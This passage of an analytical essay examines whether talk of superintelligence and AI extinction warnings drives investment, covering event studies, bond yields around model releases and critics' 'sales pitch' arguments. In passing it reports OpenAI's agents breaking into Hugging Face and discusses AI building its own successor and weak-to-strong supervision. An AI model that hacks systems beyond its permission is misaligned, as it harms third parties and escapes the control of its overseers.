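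## How investors and researchers respond to talk of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft could take AGI out of their contract, but investors still have to guess what advanced AI will be worth. If talk of superintelligence drives AI growth by helping companies raise money, investors should pay more for a stake in a company after its leader predicts superintelligence, even if its products and sales stay the same.

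Economists usually look for such effects with an event study, which compares how prices move around a dated event with how they usually move. If a company's shares rise 6% on the day of an announcement while similar shares rise 1%, the other 5% is the abnormal return. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. A single event is weak evidence because other news may have moved the price that day, but the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out over many events. Researchers can also repeat the calculation for randomly chosen placebo dates. If moves just as large are common on those dates, the events probably had no effect.

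### When a new name raises the share price

Some of the best evidence that a label can move share prices comes from the internet boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that changed their names to internet-related ".com" names. Their shares had a cumulative abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the researchers saw no sign of a later decline. The gains were similar regardless of how involved a company was with the internet.

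The label was worth that much only while investors were enthusiastic about the internet. After the crash of mid-2000, companies that removed ".com" from their names gained about 70% over the sixty days around the announcement.

There have been similar cases with AI. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI business, NewBird AI, although it had never sold AI products and had no experience with data centres (Fortune, 2026). According to Kitco's *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026), Allbirds shares rose more than sixfold, and those of the social media firm Myseum rose almost 150% after it added "AI" to its name. GMT8 Press reports that NewBird AI later fell 63% from its high. If that high was about six times the old price, the shares still cost more than twice as much as before the announcement.

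Journalists picked these two companies because their shares jumped, so the two cases don't show the average effect of a name change. Allbirds announced a new line of business along with its new name. "AI" is also a much broader label than "superintelligence", just as ".com" was broader than any particular forecast about the internet.

The analogy with OpenAI or Anthropic is even weaker. A higher share price brings a company money only if it sells new shares. Until Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, both companies raised billions privately, often from firms such as Microsoft and Amazon that could test the models and question the researchers. Those investors are unlikely to pay 74% more because of a name, though they can make mistakes too.

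Regulators worry about companies that exaggerate their use of AI, known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about how they used AI. The commission has since stepped up enforcement, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI Rebrands* (2026). The penalties show that regulators think such claims can mislead people, but they don't show how much money the claims brought in.

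In the student project *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation*, Kanzian and Klotzke (2026) analysed annual reports from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Companies that devoted more of their reports to AI had higher long-term valuations relative to their assets, but not on measures based only on the value of their shares. Writing more positively about AI produced no abnormal return in the short term. According to CFO Dive, the start-up Blue Bridge studied 275 American and European annual reports and found that companies that wrote more about AI had better-performing shares, especially if they gave specific plans and targets.

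Both results could arise even if talk has no effect on prices, because successful companies have more money to spend on AI and therefore more to write about. If investors respond, they seem to prefer concrete plans to enthusiasm. But lawyers check annual reports, so the reports contain little of the talk critics have in mind. A podcast in which a chief executive predicts superintelligence would be a better test.

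### What interest rates should do

Bonds offer a way to measure belief in AGI across the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expect transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In a simple version of the theory,

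real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of catastrophe + γ × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty.

The number γ describes how quickly an additional dollar loses value to people as they become richer. If γ is 2 and investors raise their forecast of annual growth from 2% to 5%, the interest rate should rise by 6 percentage points. A 1% annual chance of extinction should add 1 point. The last term lowers the rate because people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution.

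When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. Either way, the forecasts of people like Altman and Hassabis had not convinced the typical bond investor.

This doesn't rule out that talk of AGI helps AI companies raise money. Interest rates depend on the beliefs of millions of savers, while an AI company needs only a few rich backers who believe in AGI. Masayoshi Son could put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI without changing the price of government bonds.

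Economists don't agree on which way rates should move, either. In Maresca's model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before the technology arrives, and their beliefs push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. In another model Maresca published a year later, AI progress raises growth but lowers the interest rate on safe bonds. This can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer.

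### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for such changes with an event study. They first examined model releases from 2023 and 2024, and in July 2026 they extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For each release, they tracked the yields on US government bonds (the annual returns buyers can expect) from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after, then repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side.

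Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some information could have leaked, since outsiders had early access to several of the models.

The researchers then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of AGI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table shows how likely yield changes at least as extreme as those observed would be if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. In the first test, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. In the second, they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

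| Releases | 15 days, random dates | 15 days, shifted yields | 30 days, random dates | 30 days, shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with AGI forecast closer | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with AGI forecast further away | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The 17 releases that moved Metaculus forecasts of AGI earlier thus account for most of the effect. The result also held after checks for economic news and Federal Reserve meetings, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates made it statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

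But yields moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first effect would lower expected growth by almost 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of improving AI made investors that pessimistic.

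Other explanations don't require investors to be pessimistic. AI may be making rich people richer, and because they save a larger share of their income than other people do, this increases demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that investors may expect faster growth to improve the government's finances, which would make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this last idea, since the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

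None of these explanations has much to do with talk. A release comes with test scores, prices and a product that people can try, so it is news about what a model can do. Even if Andrews and Farboodi had measured the response perfectly, it would mostly be a response to capability. They also found no clear change in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around the releases. This suggests either that the releases didn't persuade investors that companies would soon buy many more chips, or that investors already expected them to.

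The effect on bonds is also too small to pay for much larger models. If the government's interest rate falls by 0.1 percentage points and a company's rate falls by the same amount, the company saves $100 million a year on $100 billion of borrowing. Few companies would decide to build a $100 billion data centre because of that saving.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026) repeated the bond study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Andrews and Farboodi's sample was almost entirely closed models, so Björkegren added releases of open models, which anyone can download, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The new sample had 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025.

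Yields on long-term bonds moved in opposite directions. The table shows the changes in percentage points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it.

| 30-year bonds | Closed releases | Open releases | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government bonds | Fell 0.13–0.18 | Rose 0.11–0.15 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Inflation-linked government bonds | Fell 0.07–0.10 | Rose 0.07–0.09 | 0.15–0.18 |

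Corporate bonds lasting more than three years behaved much like ordinary government bonds. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

With so few releases, an arbitrary split into two groups could produce a gap by chance, so Björkegren compared the real gap with the gaps between 5,000 pairs of random groups drawn from the same release dates. The tests supported both the gap between open and closed releases and the fall in yields after closed releases. In some tests, the rise in yields after open releases was harder to distinguish from the ordinary trend.

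Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus shifted about equally around open and closed releases, so the two should have had similar effects on yields if yields tracked only those expectations. Björkegren also split the whole sample by whether the AGI forecast had moved closer, and found no meaningful difference in yields. Both this finding and Andrews and Farboodi's later result could be right, although they seem to contradict each other. If good news about AI lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, the two effects would cancel in a mixed sample. Björkegren's estimates lean slightly in that direction but are extremely imprecise.

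Investors may also care about who will profit. A closed model mainly benefits its developer, while an open one may lead thousands of ordinary companies to borrow money to build their own systems, which would push interest rates up. The pattern may also be a coincidence of a few eventful years. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, so the difference between open and closed models is not yet well established.

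The release of DeepSeek's open model R1 had a much larger effect on shares. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a record, and the financial press blamed R1. Investors feared that companies would buy fewer chips if they could build such capable models cheaply.

### What researchers expected

The survey of AI researchers that the AI Now Institute used to dispute the companies' promises comes from a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder, and 475 people answered the survey. About 67% of respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies, as van der Weij notes, so the result mostly reflects academic opinion. The 76% who doubted that scaling would produce AGI were asked about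 all current approaches to AI, not just language models. In response to another question, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

Investors didn't act on the researchers' doubts, and OpenAI's spending commitments kept growing after the report came out in March 2025. Perhaps investors found the companies' promises more persuasive than them, as critics would say. But an investor could also have agreed with the researchers and still expected large profits from AI that fell short of AGI.

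AI models have solved open problems in mathematics since the survey, so anyone who took it as a forecast that progress would stall was wrong. The survey's narrower doubt about scaling is harder to judge, because much of the progress came from better training methods and data.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question describes the goal. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Metaculus forecasters have been more confident, consistently giving more than a 95% chance since autumn 2023 that someone will create AI with human-level intelligence before 2040.

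These forecasts are compatible with the AAAI survey, because someone can expect new methods to produce AGI by 2040 and still doubt that scaling existing methods will do so. Similarly, Sutskever now considers new ideas more important than scale.

### Fund managers lose enthusiasm

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. In August 2026, those who thought companies would not cut AI spending that year outnumbered those who expected a cut by 71 percentage points, according to Eastmoney. But in October, 45% expected an AI bubble in the coming year and 42% did not, according to JRJ's *美银调查：超配科技股的基金经理比例升至37%，创逾六年来新高* (2026).

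Investors' mood changed sharply in November, when Bank of America surveyed 169 people who together managed $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). Eastmoney's *美银基金经理调查：52%的受访者预计未来6个月将有AI超大规模厂商宣布削减资本开支* (2026) reports that a record 38% said companies were investing too much. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, and 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that the bank's strategists read the answers as a call to pause spending on AI.

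The managers acted on their doubts. In October, the percentage of managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark was 37 points higher than the percentage who held fewer. By November, the difference had dropped to 12 points.

Leaders had not toned down their talk of AGI in the meantime. Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived. On 10 November, in the middle of the survey, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. If such statements reliably made investors want more spending, the survey should have moved the other way. But other things changed too. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) connects the shift with the US midterm elections, and many managers were worried about the cloud companies' debts. The managers might have been even more pessimistic without the talk of AGI.

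Some investors were still interested, and in the same month buyers of Anthropic's shares valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Fund managers also don't set the budgets of companies like Meta and Amazon, which can pay for much of their spending from existing businesses. If those companies keep increasing their spending through 2027 against the managers' wishes, investors' enthusiasm can't be sustaining the growth.

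### The study that is missing

None of these studies separates the effect of talk of superintelligence from the effects of a company's capabilities and revenue. The ".com" study comes closest to isolating the effect of words, but those words had nothing to do with superintelligence. The bond studies concern advanced AI, but they look at responses to product releases, not to talk.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give professional investors the same accounts, test scores and computing plans from an invented AI company, and add a forecast of superintelligence within five years to a random half of the copies. If the investors who read the forecast offered more money, the forecast would be the cause. A third version should contain an equally bold forecast of ordinary sales, to show whether investors respond to superintelligence or to any optimism. The investors should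 have some of their own money at stake. Even then, the results might not predict what investors like Son would do, and a few such people supply a large share of the real money.

An event study of speeches would use real markets, but it would need many speeches. Suppose Nvidia's shares typically move 3% in a day for unrelated reasons, and a prediction of superintelligence raises them by 0.5%. For the average effect to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need

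(2 × 3 / 0.5)² = 144 predictions.

Each example would have to come on a day without a new model, a large contract or a financial report. Leaders like to talk about the future when they have something to announce, so collecting 144 such examples could take years.

Either study would measure only how the talk affects investment. To find out whether the money made models larger, researchers would also need the parameter counts of the companies' next models, which OpenAI no longer publishes.

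## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve as promotion

Some superintelligence talk consists of warnings that AI could kill everyone. Several critics argue that these warnings promote AI companies as effectively as hopeful forecasts do, though it isn't obvious why hearing them would lead anyone to invest more. Many of these critics made the argument in September and October 2026, when Anthropic employees had been discussing human extinction in public and the company was preparing to sell its shares.

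The discussion began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was 27, worked on pretraining and had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argued that their safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they thought a rival would move faster if they stopped.

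Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. He replied that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Within a week of Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluations, shared safety standards and coordinated global rules in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman and Musk supported him.

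### The sales-pitch argument

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Suppose a company says its software will soon replace every accountant. A critic who warns that this would be disastrous for accountants has accepted the company's claim about what the software can do, and an employer who reads the criticism may decide to buy the software. Richard Seymour applies the idea to warnings of extinction in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that people who warn that their product could wipe out humanity are also telling investors that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums.

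Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks stories of rogue AI bring press coverage and impress investors. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, finds a precedent in the field's name. The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

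Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their own warnings, they should stop building the technology and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

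One of Newport's readers replied that fossil-fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and carried on for profit. So an AI company may believe its own warnings and still keep building. But the fossil-fuel companies concealed the danger, presumably because they expected the truth to hurt their business, whereas AI companies publicise the dangers of their products. If the warnings are honest, AI companies either expect them to do less harm to their business or have some reason to accept that harm.

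The critics disagree about whom the warnings are meant to influence. Marx thinks they are aimed at investors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks they distract the public from data centres and AI weapons. Newport (2026), in *It’s Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, reads Amodei's essay as asking the government to slow down potential competitors while the leading companies stay ahead. These aims can conflict, because a warning that persuades a government to restrict AI could also make AI companies a worse investment. Newport's version avoids this conflict only if the rules restrict competitors more than they restrict Anthropic and OpenAI.

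A warning also counts as criti-hype only if it exaggerates what AI can do. Seymour argues that extinction warnings do, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In Seymour's view, people who fear that a model will secretly pursue some aim mistake a regular pattern in its output for a cause of its behaviour. But a system can do harm whether or not it has goals in Seymour's sense, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent by themselves, but still considers them dangerous when companies give them hacking tools and leave them unsupervised for days.

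### What the replies show about motive

Some people reject the argument that warnings of extinction are a sales pitch. They point out that many technology leaders never give such warnings, although their companies want investors too. The table compares what leaders have said with how their companies were funded.

| Company | What its leaders have said | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Donors, then investors |
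| Anthropic | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | Investors, then customers |
| xAI | Musk: warnings of extinction for more than a decade | Investors |
| Google DeepMind | Executives: AI could lead to extinction | Google |
| Mistral | Mensch, 2024: does not believe in AGI | Investors |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Advertising |
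| Microsoft | Nadella, 2023: "not at all worried" about AGI showing up | Software and cloud computing |
| Amazon | Bezos, 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" | Retail and cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Huang, 2023: has never worried about the technology | Chips |

The comparison is weaker evidence against the critics than it first appears. Three of the four companies whose leaders warn of extinction depended on outside money, while four of the five whose leaders don't give such warnings had large businesses of their own. Perhaps only companies without profits need to impress investors with the power of their technology. But people who feared AI were also more likely to start a company to build it safely, which would produce the same pattern. DeepMind and Mistral help to separate these explanations, and both count somewhat against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. DeepMind's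 leaders have warned of extinction while Google funded the company, and Mensch has raised money for Mistral without such warnings.

At least one executive thought fear of AI was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

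If fear raises money, leaders should also express more of it when they need more money. Altman expressed less, although OpenAI needed far more money in 2024 than in 2015. In June 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. Amodei published his optimistic essay "Machines of Loving Grace" a month later, when Anthropic was also trying to raise money.

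A more cynical reading of Altman's record is that he may have told Musk and Microsoft what each wanted to hear. In 2015 he needed Musk, who already feared AI, and later he needed Microsoft, whose chief executive didn't. The emails from Musk's lawsuit don't rule out this reading, though Altman had published his warning about superhuman AI three months before he proposed the project to Musk.

The warnings of September 2026 fit the sales-pitch argument better, because they came close to Anthropic's share sale. But Hubinger's statement would be a strange advertisement, because he told potential investors that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful AI company, had no plan for the most important safety problem and was "not clearly on track" to solve it. Seymour calls the statement officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc describes it as unprompted. Amodei's essay is easier to read as promotion,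 because he writes that catastrophe can be avoided if people build the technology in the right way, which Anthropic says it does.

Coxon had even less to gain. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, was prepared to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had turned down offers from the big technology companies before he became a prominent voice on the risk of extinction.

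These examples are good evidence that some of the people who warn are sincere, but people who keep their jobs and shares are harder to judge. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes a post by Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more worried. They may worry because they know more, but they also tend to own more shares. At Anthropic, many of them may have been worried before they joined, since most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

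Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AGI before DeepMind existed, so the companies can't have invented the idea to sell chatbots, though they could still use it for that purpose. Their advertisements suggest that they don't think fear appeals to ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Investors may respond differently, but these commercials provide no evidence that warnings of extinction help sell AI.

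Some critics now concede that the warnings are sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". By 9 September, Newport had also moved away from a purely financial explanation. He thought leaders such as Altman and Amodei could stop building the most dangerous agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue, so he guessed that they were pursuing a kind of technological salvation. But Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will fall behind its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which suggests that the cost would be much higher.

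The evidence suggests that most individuals who warn of catastrophe are sincere, particularly those who gave something up. It is less clear why companies publish such warnings or let their employees do so, because a chief executive can believe a warning and also notice that it makes the company look important.

### How a sincere warning can speed up AI

A warning about AI can bring in money for AI companies even if the person who gives it wants to slow the technology down. The AI critic Gary Marcus made this argument in April 2026 in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He supports more work on AI safety, but thinks that people who say AGI is near have sped up the technology they hoped to slow. In his view, by telling everyone that language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich and persuaded the White House that the technology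 was critical to the nation's survival.

Marcus's main example is a dispute between Amodei and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Amodei resisted letting the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth rejected his conditions and signed a contract with Altman instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says people who feared uncontrollable AI never considered what the government would do with a technology they had called "the hinge of history".

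Marcus's explanation is plausible, but Hegseth didn't need to fear extinction to want better surveillance and drones. The explanation depends on the claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful, which is common to warnings and hopeful forecasts. If Marcus is right about Hegseth, the case is evidence that talk of superintelligence affects governments, but it doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe add to that effect.

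President Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026 has the same ambiguity. He renamed AI "super intelligence", said that whoever wins AI wins, and rejected any global scheme to control it. He had apparently accepted the claim about AI's power and ignored the danger. But Merchant notes that Vice President Vance had taken much the same position the year before, so the September warnings can't have produced it.

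Marcus also says that the companies became rich on promises they hadn't kept, and that forecasts of AGI within two or three years were far too optimistic. Progress since then has weakened this part of his case. His argument about the effects of warnings doesn't depend on it, because an accurate warning about a powerful technology can also make people want that technology.

The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence that fear has helped the industry grow. In 2015 OpenAI's founders justified the company partly by the danger of leaving AGI to Google, and Musk, who feared extinction, gave it tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic began in 2021, when seven OpenAI employees left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei may also have contributed.

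Anthropic's founders included Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws. Without their concerns about safety, they might have stayed at OpenAI and trained similar models there. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor that knew as much about scaling as it did, and the two companies now race each other. Fear may therefore have contributed to larger training runs, even if nobody meant it to promote AI.

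### One warning, two announcements

Katch claims in *Capitalist Unrealism* that, in one case, fear led directly to funding. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Two months later, the company had raised $65 billion and was selling Claude Fable 5, which it called a "Mythos-class model" that was safe for general use. Katch wonders whether there has ever been a more successful marketing campaign.

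The warning was also a claim about the product. In tests on a version of the Firefox browser without some of its defences, Mythos turned flaws into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Anthropic's previous model. The rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed two flaws that developers had since fixed. Anyone who needs to find weaknesses in software has a reason to pay for such a model, so a warning that a model can hack is much better promotion than a warning that AI might end the world in ten years. Huang has similarly said that cybersecurity could be AI's next big application because companies will need AI to defend themselves against AI.

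But the timing Katch cites can't show how much the warning contributed to the funding round. The day before Anthropic published its claims about Mythos, news broke that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. That growth gave investors a strong reason to invest even if they ignored the warning.

When a company raises money often, some of its warnings are also likely to come shortly before a funding round by chance. If a company raises money every four months and issues warnings on random dates, about half of the warnings will fall within the two months before a round, even if they have no effect on investors.

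### When warnings frighten investors

Chip stocks fell sharply on 14 September 2026 after Amodei called for slower AI development. 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 3.4%, losing $177 billion in market value. Micron fell 5.3%, the Dutch equipment maker ASML 7.3% and the French supplier Soitec 12.6%. A Barclays strategist said investors were asking whether safety concerns would reduce capital spending.

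Nvidia's shares had already fallen by about 5% over the previous four trading days, starting on the day of Coxon's post. Some of that fall may have had other causes. But *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the 14th. These companies buy enormous numbers of chips and could save money if the race slowed, so the pattern is what one would expect if investors thought the warnings might reduce spending.

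This counts against the idea that fear automatically attracts money to AI. However, Amodei's essay described a danger and also asked for restraint, and investors may have reacted only to the request for restraint. An ordinary sales forecast had a much larger effect on Nvidia's market value, which rose by $442 billion on 27 August after the company predicted that revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 financial year. That rise was two and a half times what Nvidia lost on 14 September.

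Anthropic's warnings and its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms have also lost it some support. It lost the Pentagon's favour by acting on its concerns, not just by voicing them. A company that uses fear as advertising also gives its opponents reasons to stop it. Marcus has called for a boycott of consumer products from Anthropic and OpenAI. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on AI that builds better AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

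Anthropic's prospectus warned of existential risk, but its share sale still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. By 28 November the company's market value had fallen from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion. Investors were clearly willing to buy shares in a fast-growing company whose leaders warn of catastrophe, but there is no similar company that kept quiet about extinction to compare it with, so we can't tell from the sale whether the warnings raised or lowered the price.

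## Effects on research, policy and safety decisions

Talk of superintelligence may influence what people build and which rules they follow, even where it has no effect on the size of models. In 2026, politicians and executives used such talk to argue both for faster development and for stopping altogether, sometimes in the same month.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the pursuit of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps" that AI research already faced and that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse:

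- **Illusion of consensus:** Researchers use the same word for different goals, so they don't notice that they disagree.
- **Supercharging bad science:** A vague goal leads to claims that nobody can refute. For example, researchers may say that a model has "imagination" without checking whether its behaviour resembles the human ability.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** A definition of intelligence involves a choice about which abilities matter, but researchers present it as purely technical.
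- **Goal lottery:** A goal wins because of money, fashion or luck. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work.
- **Generality debt:** Developers promise a system that can do anything, and put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- **Normalized exclusion:** Affected communities, experts in other fields and researchers without large computers have little say.

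Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. For example, a team might try to reduce the number of tumours missed in one kind of scan, and ask radiologists and patients which errors matter most. The paper also favours spreading computing power more evenly among different goals.

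Researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this avoids some of the traps, but argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

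Their own account of AI's history complicates the argument. They blame a goal lottery for the decades in which the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models. But AGI was an unfashionable goal when DeepMind's founders adopted it in 2010, and a field that valued variety would have included them. The case against AGI as a goal is therefore much stronger now that it dominates the largest laboratories than it would have been in 2010.

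The paper collects examples and doesn't measure how much research AGI has displaced. It argues that the gap in computing power between universities and companies is especially stark for AGI, because current efforts depend on scale. But companies could have created the same gap if they had only wanted to sell better chatbots. Judging by the AAAI survey, most researchers haven't made AGI their first priority. Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case of the goal itself attracting money, because the company has nothing to sell.

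### From AGI to AI that does AI research

Some companies now have the more specific goal of building AI that can design and train its own successor, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The idea is much older, but *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase became popular on social media after Anthropic described its own progress in June 2026.

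Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent early in 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Any software company might have used AI this way to save its engineers' time, and Anthropic also sells Claude to programmers, so these figures are weak evidence about its belief in superintelligence.

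The research experiments are more relevant. In one, Anthropic tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between the weak supervisor's results and those of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

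Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path and asked its models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion from the company's best model 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

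Anthropic expects that if AI takes over the research, the pace of progress will depend on computing power and on how efficiently the AI learns to use it. A company that believes this has a reason to spend more on chips and less on hiring, whether or not it trains larger models.

### The race with China

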